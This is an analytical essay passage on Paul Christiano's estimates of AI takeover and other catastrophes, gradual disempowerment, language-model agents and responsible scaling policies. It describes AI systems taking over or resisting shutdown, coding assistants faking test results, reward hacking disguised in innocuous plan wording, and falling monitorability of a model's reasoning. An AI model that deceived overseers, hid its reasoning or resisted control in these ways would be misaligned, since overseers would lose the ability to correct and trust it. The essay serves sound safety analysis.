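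None of the figures is strictly a probability of extinction. Christiano counted the 9% for deaths without a takeover toward both the 20% and the 46%, but he defined it as the chance of most people dying in the first and labelled it extinction in the second. A war that killed 60% of humanity would count toward the 20%, but not toward the 46% if the survivors rebuilt what they had lost. He conceded that he had been imprecise, and thought that using the same figure for both outcomes was close to right, though he was not sure.

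This limits what anyone can infer from comparing his numbers with another person's. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later put the chance of doom at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so at least three quarters of his bad futures end in extinction by 2050. To find the matching share for Christiano, one reader divided 20% by 46% and got 43%, but argued that the true share must be lower. The 20% covers the death of most people rather than everyone, and its ten-year window would run past 2050 if powerful AI did not arrive until 2045. The reader guessed less than 30%. Christiano's total is almost four times Buterin's, but extinction by 2050 makes up a much smaller share of it.

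Another reader was surprised by how large a chance the figures left for people to survive a takeover, and suggested that this might be because humans would remain useful for a while or because developers would partly succeed at alignment. Christiano's answer was closer to the second. He thought survival depended mainly on whether the AI systems cared a little about humans, and he found several sources of such concern plausible, such as something like ordinary morality, or complicated and messy values in which people play some part.

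They might also have strategic reasons. In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. In a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, which gives it a reason to respect values other than its own.

AI that cares only slightly about humans might still keep them alive, because a civilisation of advanced machines could do so with very little of its resources. The takeover itself is more dangerous, since such a system may still kill people if this makes winning much easier. Christiano said he had not thought deeply about the question, because a world run by AI that cares little for humans looked pretty bad to him in any case. He cared whether the chance of everyone dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but it made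 little difference to what he worked on.

### How precise the figures are

Christiano told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". The remark is partly a joke, but even rounding to one significant figure would turn 22% into 20% and 46% into 50%, so the difference between 20% and 22% is not meaningful. He described the numbers as best guesses that quantify his beliefs, and said they did not come from a calibrated model.

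He also gave different numbers on different days, sometimes because he had considered new evidence, but usually because his sense of the question had just shifted. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If his takeover estimate varies in the same proportion, he could give any figure from about 15% to 29% instead of 22% without changing his mind, so a later figure in that range is poor evidence that he has revised his view. A commenter suggested that he report the average of his daily answers, or the range they usually fall in. Either would reduce the effect of daily variation, though a stable average could still be wrong.

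Only the 15% guess, for takeover by systems that humans build, had much to do with Christiano's job. He said he had thought about the others a bit in passing. He did not recommend deferring to him on the 15%, and "definitely wouldn't recommend" it for the rest. This advice applies above all to the 46%, which looks most like a single answer to the question people kept asking him. About two thirds of that figure (31 of the 46 points) comes from the guesses he had thought about least.

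Another commenter sketched estimates without trying to make them accurate, and many were similar to Christiano's. This person also thought that many people would live reasonably well in about half of takeovers, which reduced a 30% chance of everyone dying to 15–20%. The commenter guessed that the agreement mostly showed how little information such numbers carry, and did not take it as confirmation. That seems right, because two people who are both very unsure will tend to pick numbers somewhere in the middle, whatever their reasons.

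### If nobody tries to prevent it

A reader asked whether the figures assumed that people would take precautions. Christiano answered that they were all-things-considered estimates, which allow for people doing their best to prevent the risk. The 15% is therefore the risk he expected to remain after those efforts. An estimate of this kind can be low either because the problem is easy or because people work hard on it.

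In a separate exchange, Christiano gave a 50% chance of takeover if there were no policy effort whatsoever to avoid it, and compared this with his 22% estimate under realistic efforts. He then said he should have compared it with his 15% estimate, because the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build. If people went on making no effort indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was quite likely, perhaps 80–90%, provided that nothing else went wrong first.

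On these numbers, effort prevents 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the takeovers by human-built systems that would otherwise happen. The figures also imply something about the systems that come later. Let *q* be the chance of a later takeover once the systems that humans built have failed to take over or never tried. With realistic effort:

0.15 + 0.85 × *q* = 0.22, so *q* is about 0.08

With no effort at all:

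0.50 + 0.50 × *q* = 0.80 to 0.90, so *q* is between 0.6 and 0.8

The comparison is rough because the 80–90% assumes that no other disaster intervenes, but the gap is large. Getting through the first stage safely is very reassuring if people and their AI systems keep working on the problem, and much less so if nobody does.

A later essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, describes how that work might go. AI about as capable as people first has to build a slightly more capable successor that can still be trusted, rather than align a vastly superior machine straight away. This is much like the problem its own makers faced, and the AI can use the same training methods or invent better tools for inspecting the successor. The argument supports a low *q* only if the first systems are trustworthy and somebody sets them to work on alignment.

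It is unclear what "no effort" would mean. Christiano considered it a serious ambiguity that voluntary measures cannot easily be separated from regulation. In his first answer he ruled out only policy, and imagined that companies might still solve the problem because they wanted to sell a good product or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. In the correction he ruled out any effort to avoid takeover. A company that stops its coding assistant from faking test results because customers have complained is making an effort to fix the assistant's behavior, but not to avoid takeover. He gave 50% both times, although the second condition looks stricter, and said that making no effort at all did not seem a fully coherent idea. The 50% should therefore carry even less weight than the 15%.

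The 50% is Christiano's estimate of how likely a takeover is if nobody tries to prevent one. It is also compatible with the near-total loss he had described to Filan, which was his estimate of how bad a complete failure of alignment would be.

### Whether takeover is the default

Christiano gave these conditional estimates in reply to a more pessimistic commenter, who wanted to split the question in two. The first part was how likely extinction, takeover or disempowerment is if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. The commenter put this above 95%, on the intuition that building transformative AI is somewhat easier than aligning it. The second was how likely governments, companies and society are to react well enough to avert this default. The commenter gave no number but was not optimistic, citing the response to COVID and the race between the big AI companies, though they saw some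 of the responses to that spring's open letter from the Future of Life Institute as slight evidence for a good reaction.

Christiano thought the gap between his 50% and the commenter's 95% pointed to a real disagreement. He had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and he had so far not found the arguments that takeover is a very strong default persuasive. He added that someone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix could reasonably double his takeover probabilities.

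Doubling roughly fits his other numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is a 50% chance the problem is hard, that a hard problem always leads to takeover if nobody makes an effort, and that an easy one never does. The chance of takeover without effort is then 50%. If the 22% also comes entirely from hard cases, the chance of takeover in those cases is 44%. On this reading, Christiano thought people were slightly more likely than not to avoid takeover even if the problem is hard, so he disagreed with the commenter about how people would respond as well as about how hard the problem is.

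The commenter then clarified that the 95% figure assumed people's efforts would prove insufficient for how dangerous AI actually turned out to be, not that nobody would try anything. Only massive intervention would be enough if a small team could secretly reach superintelligence in a few months with a handful of chips, but milder measures might be enough if the technology were less dangerous. The commenter thought survival by luck, despite plainly inadequate measures, was very unlikely.

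This makes the 95% much easier to defend but much less informative. If measures count as insufficient whenever they fail to prevent a takeover, the probability is 100% by definition. The commenter avoided that by leaving room for luck, but the number then measures how rarely people survive inadequate precautions rather than how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept the same number and just expect precautions to be inadequate less often.

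Christiano himself could accept it without changing his total:

22% ≈ 23% (measures prove inadequate) × 95% (takeover, if they do)

On this version, the two sides might agree about the 95% and disagree only about the 23%, and the commenter's pessimism about governments and companies is directly relevant to the 23%. The commenter's claim that alignment is harder than building AI is needed for a different conclusion, that takeover would be almost certain if nobody intervened. Christiano was disputing that conclusion. Anyone who holds it with 95% confidence must be nearly sure that ordinary product development would fail to produce trustworthy systems, that the untrustworthy ones would try to take over, and that nothing else in the world could stop them.

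A second commenter defended the last of these points, arguing that some firms might show proper concern but many others would not without new policy. Perhaps one careful developer would then have to take drastic action to stop the rest. Christiano replied that a mixture of cautious and incautious people does not obviously lead to takeover. In his scenario, there were no new laws against AI and developers did not act as paramilitaries, but they did sell AI to the police and the military, who would use it to enforce existing law and win wars. To take over, a reckless company's AI would then have to defeat everyone else's. This defense depends on the authorities' AI being reliable, and it fails if all the leading systems share a flaw from their training, which is the danger Christiano had described in February.

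Asked how much worse his estimates would be if every alignment researcher quit, Christiano said that they depended little on any research then under way. He was uncertain about how hard the problem was. He did not know whether deceptive alignment would occur, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, or how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. He had equally little sympathy for people who were confident that the risk was real and hard to fix and for people who were confident that it was unreal or easy to fix.

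*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* tries to settle the last of his unknowns. An AI that plans to kill everyone has to invent its weapons in secret, while AI systems that help people prevent this can have all the computing power, data and human cooperation they need. The essay concludes that the helpful systems will probably be capable enough to stop such an AI before it is capable enough to succeed. This is a sensible reason to doubt that takeover is the default outcome, but it assumes that those systems are really helping, so it cannot settle the question about deceptive alignment.

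Pessimistic arguments often make assumptions about some of these unknowns. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argues that takeover is likely if companies race forward, make only a naive effort at safety, and reach transformative AI by training on human feedback across many kinds of task. The essay makes the first two assumptions to set aside the question of how people would respond to warnings, and does not claim that they are true. A naive effort is more than Christiano's "no effort", and unlike the commenter's condition, it does not imply that the effort falls short.

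*The Problem*, a later case for strict policy, argues that building a superintelligence would be lethally dangerous if it had the wrong goals, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Christiano could accept the danger and still doubt that developers would build a superintelligence with the wrong goals by default. He might also question how often the result would be lethal, since his own figures leave room for survival after a takeover.

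His 50% estimate also has a weakness. It requires that the problem could be solved without anyone working on it, and he mainly suggested that companies would solve it while making good products. But customers complain only about faked results they discover, so market pressure will not favour a system that never fakes over one that fakes only when it is unlikely to be caught. The system a company ends up selling would depend on which of the two its training produces, a question Christiano had left open in February.

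## Gradual loss, war and other bad outcomes in the 2023 estimates

Christiano's April 2023 breakdown gives no separate probability for gradual loss. Half of his 2019 essay had described this outcome, in which institutions pursue what they can measure until people no longer influence where society is heading. He might have counted it in the 22% for AI takeover, in the 15% for other irreversible mistakes, or in neither, depending on details that the 2019 essay left open.

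The first of these details is what "takeover" means. Two months before he posted the breakdown, Christiano told the February workshop that he was using the word as shorthand for total human disempowerment. That definition covers a gradual loss of control, such as people handing over their institutions to systems with the wrong values over twenty years, as well as a sudden seizure of power.

But another exchange at the workshop suggests a narrower meaning. An audience member pointed out that a large fraction of humanity might already die if the power grid failed. Christiano thought this plausible but not very interesting, since one could say much the same of cars. He said the striking claim was that misaligned AI systems might want to take over. On this view, a catastrophe would come from the systems' own aims, not merely from complete dependence on machines.

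### One scenario, several places to count it

Suppose a country lets AI systems run its budget, schools and hospitals, and scores the systems on economic growth, exam results and patient satisfaction. No system hides anything, resists correction or seeks power. Over the years, laws and careers adapt to the scores. Ministers sign plans they cannot understand, and a party that wants to change the scores has to rely on AI analysis that judges the proposal by those same scores. People live comfortably but have no real say in how the country is run. This scenario is close to what many readers thought Part I of the 2019 essay described.

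| Assumption | Where the case belongs |
|---|---|
| Takeover means that AI systems decide what happens and people cannot overrule them | The 22% for takeover |
| Takeover requires AI systems that want control, and the damage is permanent | The 15% for other irreversible mistakes |
| Takeover requires AI systems that want control, and most people die within ten years of powerful AI | The 9% for mass death without takeover |
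| People could still change course if they tried hard enough | Outside the 46% altogether |

Moving a permanent loss of control from one line to another leaves the 46% total unchanged, but it can change the takeover figure substantially. If the whole 15% for other mistakes consisted of slow handovers like this one, the broad definition of "takeover" would raise that figure from 22% to 37%. This upper limit is surely much too high, because Christiano also had quite different mistakes in mind.

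Christiano's own version of Part I ends in a robot takeover, so it probably belongs under takeover on either meaning of the word. The milder version, in which no AI ever seeks power, fits better under other mistakes. The slow half of the 2019 essay therefore seems to be split between two of the 2023 categories. Christiano gave no probability for either version in 2019 or 2023, so there is no way to say whether he had come to think either one more or less likely.

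The 46% covers only outcomes in which any way back is lost within ten years of powerful AI, though the worst consequences may come much later. The invented country would count if its people had lost the ability to change course by year ten, even if life there stayed pleasant for another century, but it would not count if they lost that ability in year thirty.

### Takeover by later systems

Christiano put the probability at 7% that the AI people build does not take over but builds smarter AI, "and there is a takeover some day further down the line." This later takeover would come after people had stopped contributing much to the research, since he counted any earlier one in the 15% for human-built systems.

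A slow failure could easily fall within the 7%. For example, each generation of AI might design and check the next, passing on slightly less concern for what people want. If every generation kept 98% of its predecessor's concern, about half would be left after 35 generations, although no single step would look alarming. These numbers are invented, and Christiano did not describe such a process in the breakdown. A revolt by a later generation would also count toward the 7%.

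By "further down the line", Christiano still mostly meant within ten years of people building powerful AI. In a comment under the post, he explained that by then the world would probably be moving fast enough for a lot to happen in a decade. Thirty-five generations of machines might therefore pass within that time, which could leave people very little time to respond even if the process took many steps.

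### War and terrorism

The 9% is Christiano's estimate of the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover. His examples were more destructive war and terrorism, caused directly by building AI or arising during the rapid change that follows. People would still be giving the orders if, for instance, AI helped a state design a new weapon, or upset the balance between two nuclear powers so quickly that one of them struck first.

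War can also set off the AI revolt in his takeover stories. If two countries destroy each other with AI-designed weapons and the survivors still govern themselves, the deaths count toward the 9%. If the armies' AI systems stop obeying both governments during the war and take over, the deaths count toward the 11% for deaths from takeover. The 9% alone therefore understates the danger of great-power war in his account.

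Slow institutional failure could also cause mass death without a takeover. A government that relies on reassuring indicators might not notice an engineered disease spreading until it is too late to contain it. Christiano did not say how much of the 9%, if any, he meant for such cases.

### Driving ourselves crazy

The 15% for other mistakes is the most vaguely described of the three. It covers "messing it up in some other way" during a period of accelerated technological change. Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, or making unwise commitments, but he did not expand on them in the list. An unwise commitment might be a treaty that machines enforce forever, even after its signatories come to regret the terms.

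One reader was surprised that he rated these dangers as roughly comparable to takeover, and suggested that work on reducing them might be very valuable, if anyone could find a way to do it, because so few people were trying. Another replied that these dangers were probably much harder to influence than takeover because they come later, when people already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour. This is a good argument against trying to solve all of them in advance. It applies less well to slow mistakes, which may begin well before that labour is available, and it depends on people who are going crazy using the labour sensibly.

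It can be hard to say, even in principle, whether a dystopia is permanent. In a discussion of *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post that turns the breakdown into diagrams, a commenter imagined a dictator whom AI has made immortal and impossible to overthrow. The future would then depend on the psychology of one person, who might relent after a thousand years. The commenter thought such a future was clearly not good, but not irreversibly bad either, because something much better could still follow. A 90% chance of a thousand years of tyranny would be an excellent reason to slow down and improve the odds rather than rush ahead, yet the breakdown would not count that tyranny as damage.

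The commenter was right that these two categories do not exhaust the possibilities, but the objection applies mainly to people who read the remaining 54% as the chance of a good future, which Christiano did not call it. Several readers also wanted to know how bad the futures without mass death would be, and one noted the enormous difference between the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and deliberate, efficient torture. Both count equally as irreversible damage in the 46% estimate.

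### Whether the world is robust

Outcomes other than takeover account for 24 points of the 46%, more than half. The commenter who gave 80–90%, and who had expected Christiano's total to be nearer 20%, noticed this and asked what Christiano would call the risk if he thought most of it was not "from AI", since phrases such as "AI risk" might not suit it.

A second commenter accepted the danger of takeover but doubted most of the rest. This person thought people were somewhat more likely to solve alignment before AI could take over than after, and put the odds at 60 to 40. There was also a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse, such as somebody using AI to make weapons, and a 33% chance that events would not fit any of these categories. The commenter's results were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom and 36% for a fine outcome, which the following multiplication reproduces:

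takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24%

misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 = 7%

fine: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 36%

Takeover and misuse together make up the 31%. Without the unclassified third, the probabilities become 36% for takeover, 10% for misuse and 54% for a fine outcome. The two bad outcomes then total 46%, the same as Christiano's total. The match is a coincidence, since both people were guessing, but it makes their disagreement about takeover easy to see. The commenter attributed 36 of the 46 points to takeover, and Christiano attributed 22.

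The commenter reasoned that the world is really robust and that derailing it would take active effort. An AI trying to take over makes such an effort, as does a terrorist, but on this view, if a society only drifts into a bad arrangement, something will usually correct it.

Christiano answered that the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover "or other failures", because no outer feedback loop corrects things when they go wrong. He did not spell out the mechanism, but one way to understand it is to compare humanity with a company. A company that deceives itself about its products loses customers to competitors and must change or go out of business. Humanity as a whole has no competitor. If everyone adopts the same mad ideology, no outsiders will replace them, and as long as people still eat and have children, they may never receive a signal strong enough to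 make them reconsider. A plague, by contrast, gives survivors a strong reason to prevent another one.

The commenter replied that they agreed with all of this, which is hard to reconcile with leaving only 7 percentage points for catastrophe outside takeover. They may have agreed only loosely, or thought such failures belonged in the unclassified third, which is large enough to hold them. Christiano's answer explains why his 15% for other mistakes is larger than his 9% for mass death, but it doesn't show that 15% is right, because countries do compete with one another, which could expose one country's mistake before every other country has copied it.

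### Losing influence when no AI is plotting

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a later and much more detailed account of gradual loss, with competition as the main cause. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI system ever seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people now. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and the buyer has money mainly because they can do useful work too. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. An economy that ignored people would lose its workers and most of its customers. People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think its dependence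 on their work and spending does more to keep it serving them.

If AI does the work, that dependence ends. Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and wages stop being people's main source of money. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. Machines replace its police and soldiers, who could once refuse orders. Ideologies that ruin their believers have also tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such ideologies alive and spread them without human believers.

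These mechanisms explain much of what Christiano had described only briefly. An ideology that no longer needs healthy believers could lead people to drive themselves crazy, and a state that no longer needs its citizens could become a permanent dystopia. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone, an obvious remedy, may fail. People would come to rely on the state for their income just when it no longer needed them.

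They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people remain wealthy but have less and less influence, from an extreme one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs. If no AI seeks control, the milder outcome would count toward Christiano's 15% for other mistakes once it became irreversible. The extreme one could count toward the 9% if it killed most people soon enough.

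Kulveit and colleagues cite the 2019 essay as an argument that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That describes the essay better than Christiano's later views, since by June 2022 he saw a good chance of an abrupt AI coup. A deeper difference is that the machines in Christiano's stories pursue something other than what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, every system may do exactly what its user asks while the firms and governments that use such systems drift away from everyone else's interests. Solving alignment would therefore remove most of the danger behind Christiano's 22% but little of the danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

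Shulman's old objection, that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems, applies here with more force. Kulveit and colleagues hope for something similar when they propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep pace with the competition. But each owner of an aligned system has a reason to ask it for an advantage over the others, and no one is specifically responsible for asking it to preserve human influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Neither that nor the argument about incentives settles whether people could find one with the help of very capable and honest advisers.

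*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out a different weakness. The scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. The governments and firms that are failing the public would have to keep paying for chips and data centres through strikes, recessions and changes of leadership. Competition may well be strong enough to ensure this, but it would have to stay strong for years.

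Some people consider gradual loss far more likely than Christiano did. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, who in 2024 saw an "additional 50% chance" that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination of these. That estimate alone is higher than Christiano's total for irreversible damage of every kind. In Christiano's breakdown, this outcome would count as takeover if the word is defined broadly, and as mass death without takeover if it is defined narrowly.

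### What he said about these outcomes in 2026

Christiano defined takeover more fully in a public lecture in November 2026, the text of which appears in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and are in charge as humans are today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition still does not include speed. The invented country remains a borderline case, because a system that maximises patient satisfaction arguably pursues a goal, but the comparison with an army suggests systems that resist being stopped, which those in the example never do.

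He added that many people would quite likely die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, and that even if they survived, the takeover would end human sovereignty and self-determination. Part I had described the same loss in 2019, but he now presented it as the result of a takeover that could happen within three years.

Christiano still told reporters and audiences parts of the slow story that autumn. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicted in October that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to check other AI. In 2019 he had expected this across the whole economy, and now he expected it soon inside the laboratories. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in the second lecture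 he also mentioned the risk of not using AI when other people, companies and countries do. In both the 2019 essay and *Gradual Disempowerment*, this pressure keeps anyone from stepping back.

The estimates from that autumn cover fewer outcomes. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his estimates for a catastrophic loss of control and for takeover, but none for war, dictatorship or slow erosion. A change in those estimates therefore cannot be used to update the 9% or the 15% from April 2023, and even a much higher chance of takeover would be compatible with any view about the other outcomes.

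## Language-model agents and the expected pace of progress, 2023 to 2025

Three months after the April 2023 breakdown of his estimates, Christiano made one of his more hopeful arguments, about language-model agents. In these programs, a user gives a language model a goal, and the model uses tools to pursue it over many steps. It writes a plan, takes the first step, reads the result and writes the next step, all in ordinary language. AutoGPT, which became popular in spring 2023, worked this way, though not yet well.

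Christiano made the argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post from July 2023. An evaluation team at his Alignment Research Center was measuring what language-model agents could do, and had asked him to explain publicly why he wanted the team to share more of its findings.

### Why readable steps might be safer

Christiano compared two ways of reaching the same level of ability. In end-to-end training, developers train one large network on whole tasks and reward it for the final result. They can instead combine many calls to a weaker model, each doing a job a person would understand and passing on its result in a form a person can read.

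Suppose a hospital wants shorter waiting times. A network trained end to end on the average wait may learn to discourage sick people from joining the list, because this lowers the average. An agent that works in language would have to propose discouraging patients before doing it. The model chooses each step by guessing what a person who understood the goal would approve of, so the hospital never has to reduce its goal to a number, and there is no score to hack. Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a plan that people found unacceptable. It now seemed to him that agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. The agent incidents of 2026 bear directly on this expectation.

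His next reason concerned deceptive alignment, which he linked to the complexity of whatever is trained as a single piece. If good agent design gets more out of weaker models, AI can reach a given level of ability with simpler pieces. That level might be enough for AI to help with alignment research, or to persuade governments to act. Dividing the work into parts also lets people see what the whole system is doing and intervene in more places.

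He had held a version of this view since about 2015. An agent that takes many steps can solve a harder problem than the model inside it could solve in a single step, so its judgements can serve as the reward for training the next model. He considered this the most plausible way to get from systems weaker than people to trustworthy systems that surpass them. He called the safety benefit of agents large, but he was reasoning from how such systems work and had no measurements to support the claim.

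### Whether to speed agents up

If agents are the safer approach, it might seem that developers should hurry to improve them. Christiano didn't go that far. Companies were spending billions on larger models, and if they spent only millions on agents, a small later investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. Improving agents early would use up those easy gains. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later on. He also guessed that a day later on was worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers would be studying more dangerous systems and governments would be taking them more seriously. On these guesses, the gain and the loss cancel out:

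−1 day now + (0.5 days later × 2) = 0

He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days in place of the half day, which would put the result anywhere between a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.8. The half-day figure also can't apply to every kind of progress, since speeding everything up by a day must bring powerful AI a day closer. He thought the easy gains were largest in neglected areas, and that agents were one such area.

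The safety benefit is a reason to speed up agents, but successful agents would also attract more investment, which counts against doing so. Christiano called himself ambivalent and tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance. But he strongly discouraged anyone from working on them for the sake of safety, because commercial researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

He was much more confident about publishing test results. His wild guess was that the benefits of sharing information about what AI can do were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. A developer who underestimates a system may, for example, wrongly assume that it cannot tell a test from the real world.

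### When the steps stop being readable

The safety argument holds only if the readable steps determine the agent's behaviour. Christiano excluded systems in which each model call is one of many "cogs in the Turing machine" and a person could read every message without understanding what the whole system was doing.

A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* doubted that AI would develop in the direction Christiano hoped for. The commenter expected developers to use more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, so that models would learn to do internally the planning that language-model agents do in visible steps. The commenter suggested a bet on how well transparent steps would describe what language models could do.

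In the hospital example, things would go wrong if developers trained the language agent on the average wait after all. Training would strengthen any sequence of steps that ended in a low average wait. The steps would still be in English, but the model would choose them because similar steps had earned reward, whether or not a person would approve. If the developers also penalised every plan that mentioned discouraging patients, training would favour plans that discouraged patients but described it in other words. An overseer would then see a sensible plan and a falling average wait.

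In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is, roughly, how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The fall could mean that training taught the model to hide things, or only that the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Overseers lose the advantage Christiano described in either case. His comparison may still be right, because a system whose reasoning people can follow is probably safer than an equally capable one whose reasoning they can't. But the commenter doubted that developers would keep building such systems, and the Astra result supports that doubt.

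### Timelines in October 2023

In the October 2023 podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. Christiano took this to mean capturing about a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. He estimated a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

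For the 2030 figure, AI would have to be able to do human jobs by about 2026 or 2027, because Christiano allowed a couple of years for the industrial growth that would follow. He gave about a 50% chance that models would be clever enough within three or four years. He also gave about a 50% chance that even a clever enough model would need a lot of extra work, such as collecting data and changing how an office operates, before it could take over most jobs. This leaves about 25%, which he reduced further to allow for deliberate slowdowns, slow adoption, and the possibility that companies would not build such large models in time.

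Long tasks might also be harder to learn. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, but a model learning to do a month's work gets far fewer examples. In the worst case, which Christiano still considered quite plausible, the cost of training would rise in proportion to the length of the task.

Both numbers were six to nine months old, and he thought the 40% probably dated from before ChatGPT. He got about 60% when he tried to derive the 2040 figure from his guesses about jobs, and he did not know which of the two he would endorse on reflection. In 2019, he had given about 10% by 2030 and 25–30% by 2040. He explained that each year without such AI makes it much less likely to arrive by 2030, which roughly offsets the good progress, while the progress matters more for 2040 because that date is further away.

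Both figures are higher than the ones he had given Filan in December 2021, even though they are for slightly earlier dates and what looks like a more demanding achievement. His timelines had therefore probably shortened.

### Losing control and giving it away

Christiano described to Patel the same two kinds of dangerous system as in his February talk. He thought GPT-4 was about capable enough for researchers to produce weak examples of reward-seeking with some help, and that GPT-5 might plausibly provide compelling ones. He expected systems that hide unrelated goals to come somewhat later, but he would not put the chance that GPT-5 would do this below one in a thousand.

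His median bad scenario was also much the same as in that talk, but he now put more emphasis on why nobody switches the machines off. AI might eventually be able to prevent a shutdown by force, but he expected competition to prevent it much sooner. For example, an army at war cannot turn off its robots just because some are behaving strangely.

Holding AI back would carry a different danger. If countries refuse to let AI run their armies, an escaped AI system not bound by that restriction would gain a growing advantage over them as the technology improves. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly start by working with people. Some of them would doubt the danger, others would be fooled or coerced, and some might knowingly accept a takeover if it was unclear whether anyone would die.

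He again gave even odds that a takeover would kill people, and explained how the acausal trade he had mentioned in April might protect them. An AI that seems to have won cannot be sure that it is in the real world. It might be in a simulation run by humans who succeeded at alignment and want to know which systems would have spared them. Defeated humans have nothing to offer in return for their lives, but the humans running the simulation could give a system that spared people a billionth of the universe. Sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources that even a small chance of this reward could make it worthwhile. Christiano thought this reasoning probably works, though it depends heavily on how an alien mind would respond to an unusual argument.

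Patel also asked when people should hand the future over to AI. Christiano distinguished this from delegating to AI. In the future he typically imagined, AI systems run companies and fight wars for groups of people who still compete with one another. This resembles the setting of his failure stories, except that the systems really act for the people they represent. He wanted people to be able to build such systems without also having to decide whether machines should replace humans.

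Christiano was then a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the AI company's board. But he said he would be unhappy if Anthropic decided whether to replace humanity, or if he had to decide himself. He doubted he would be comfortable with doing so even after a hundred years. He preferred people to keep improving their society over many generations and work out what they wanted.

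He also said that if developers concluded their systems were like people who would revolt if they could, they should mostly stop building them, for moral reasons as well as for safety. He did not think better methods of suppressing a revolt would make it acceptable to create a trillion such beings.

### How much scaling policies could help

By then Christiano was urging AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy states how capable an AI system a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when the developer would have to stop until those protections improve. The evaluation team that had asked Christiano for the July post later took the name METR.

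In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), Christiano wrote that a very good policy could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk if a company implemented it effectively. He thought clearer signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead companies either to manage the danger or to pause. He worried mainly about whether companies would adopt good policies and follow them.

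A tenfold reduction requires this sequence to prevent nine out of ten catastrophes. If warning signs come in time in 95% of cases, the response also has to work in about 95% of those:

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

Christiano thought the chance was well over 90% that one threshold in Anthropic's policy would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He gave no figure for the response to that trigger, which seems harder to be sure of.

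A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the tenfold claim wild, because much of the variation in outcomes comes from how difficult alignment is, which a policy can't change. If alignment is very hard, a policy could still help by keeping development paused, but a company would then have to stay paused for years while its competitors carried on.

Christiano thought that even if these policies cut the risk tenfold, people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction were not acting responsibly. This suggests a starting risk of around 10%, close to the 11% he had given in April for takeovers that kill most people. But dividing his April figures by ten would not show what good policies would achieve, because those figures already account for the precautions he expected, which may have included some policies like these.

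Christiano did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, and said a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included computing hardware would reduce risk further, but that it would have major downsides and was politically unlikely. He also thought a pause in the West alone might drive development elsewhere, and that if chip production continued, AI would catch up quickly once the pause ended.

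Christiano told Patel that he would want two kinds of evidence for a human-level system. Developers could test whether it misbehaves when it seems to have a real opportunity, and then train a model to tell these tests from real cases. If that model can't tell them apart, the tests probably reflect real behaviour. He expected this method to fail at some level of ability.

The other evidence would come from trying to create deceptive alignment in the laboratory. Researchers could train a system to pursue paper clips, teach it how its own training works, and then train it to pursue apples. When training appeared to have ended, a system whose goal had really changed would keep pursuing apples, while a deceptive one would go back to paper clips. If researchers produced the deception, they would have to show that they could detect and fix it with methods that would also work on deployed systems.

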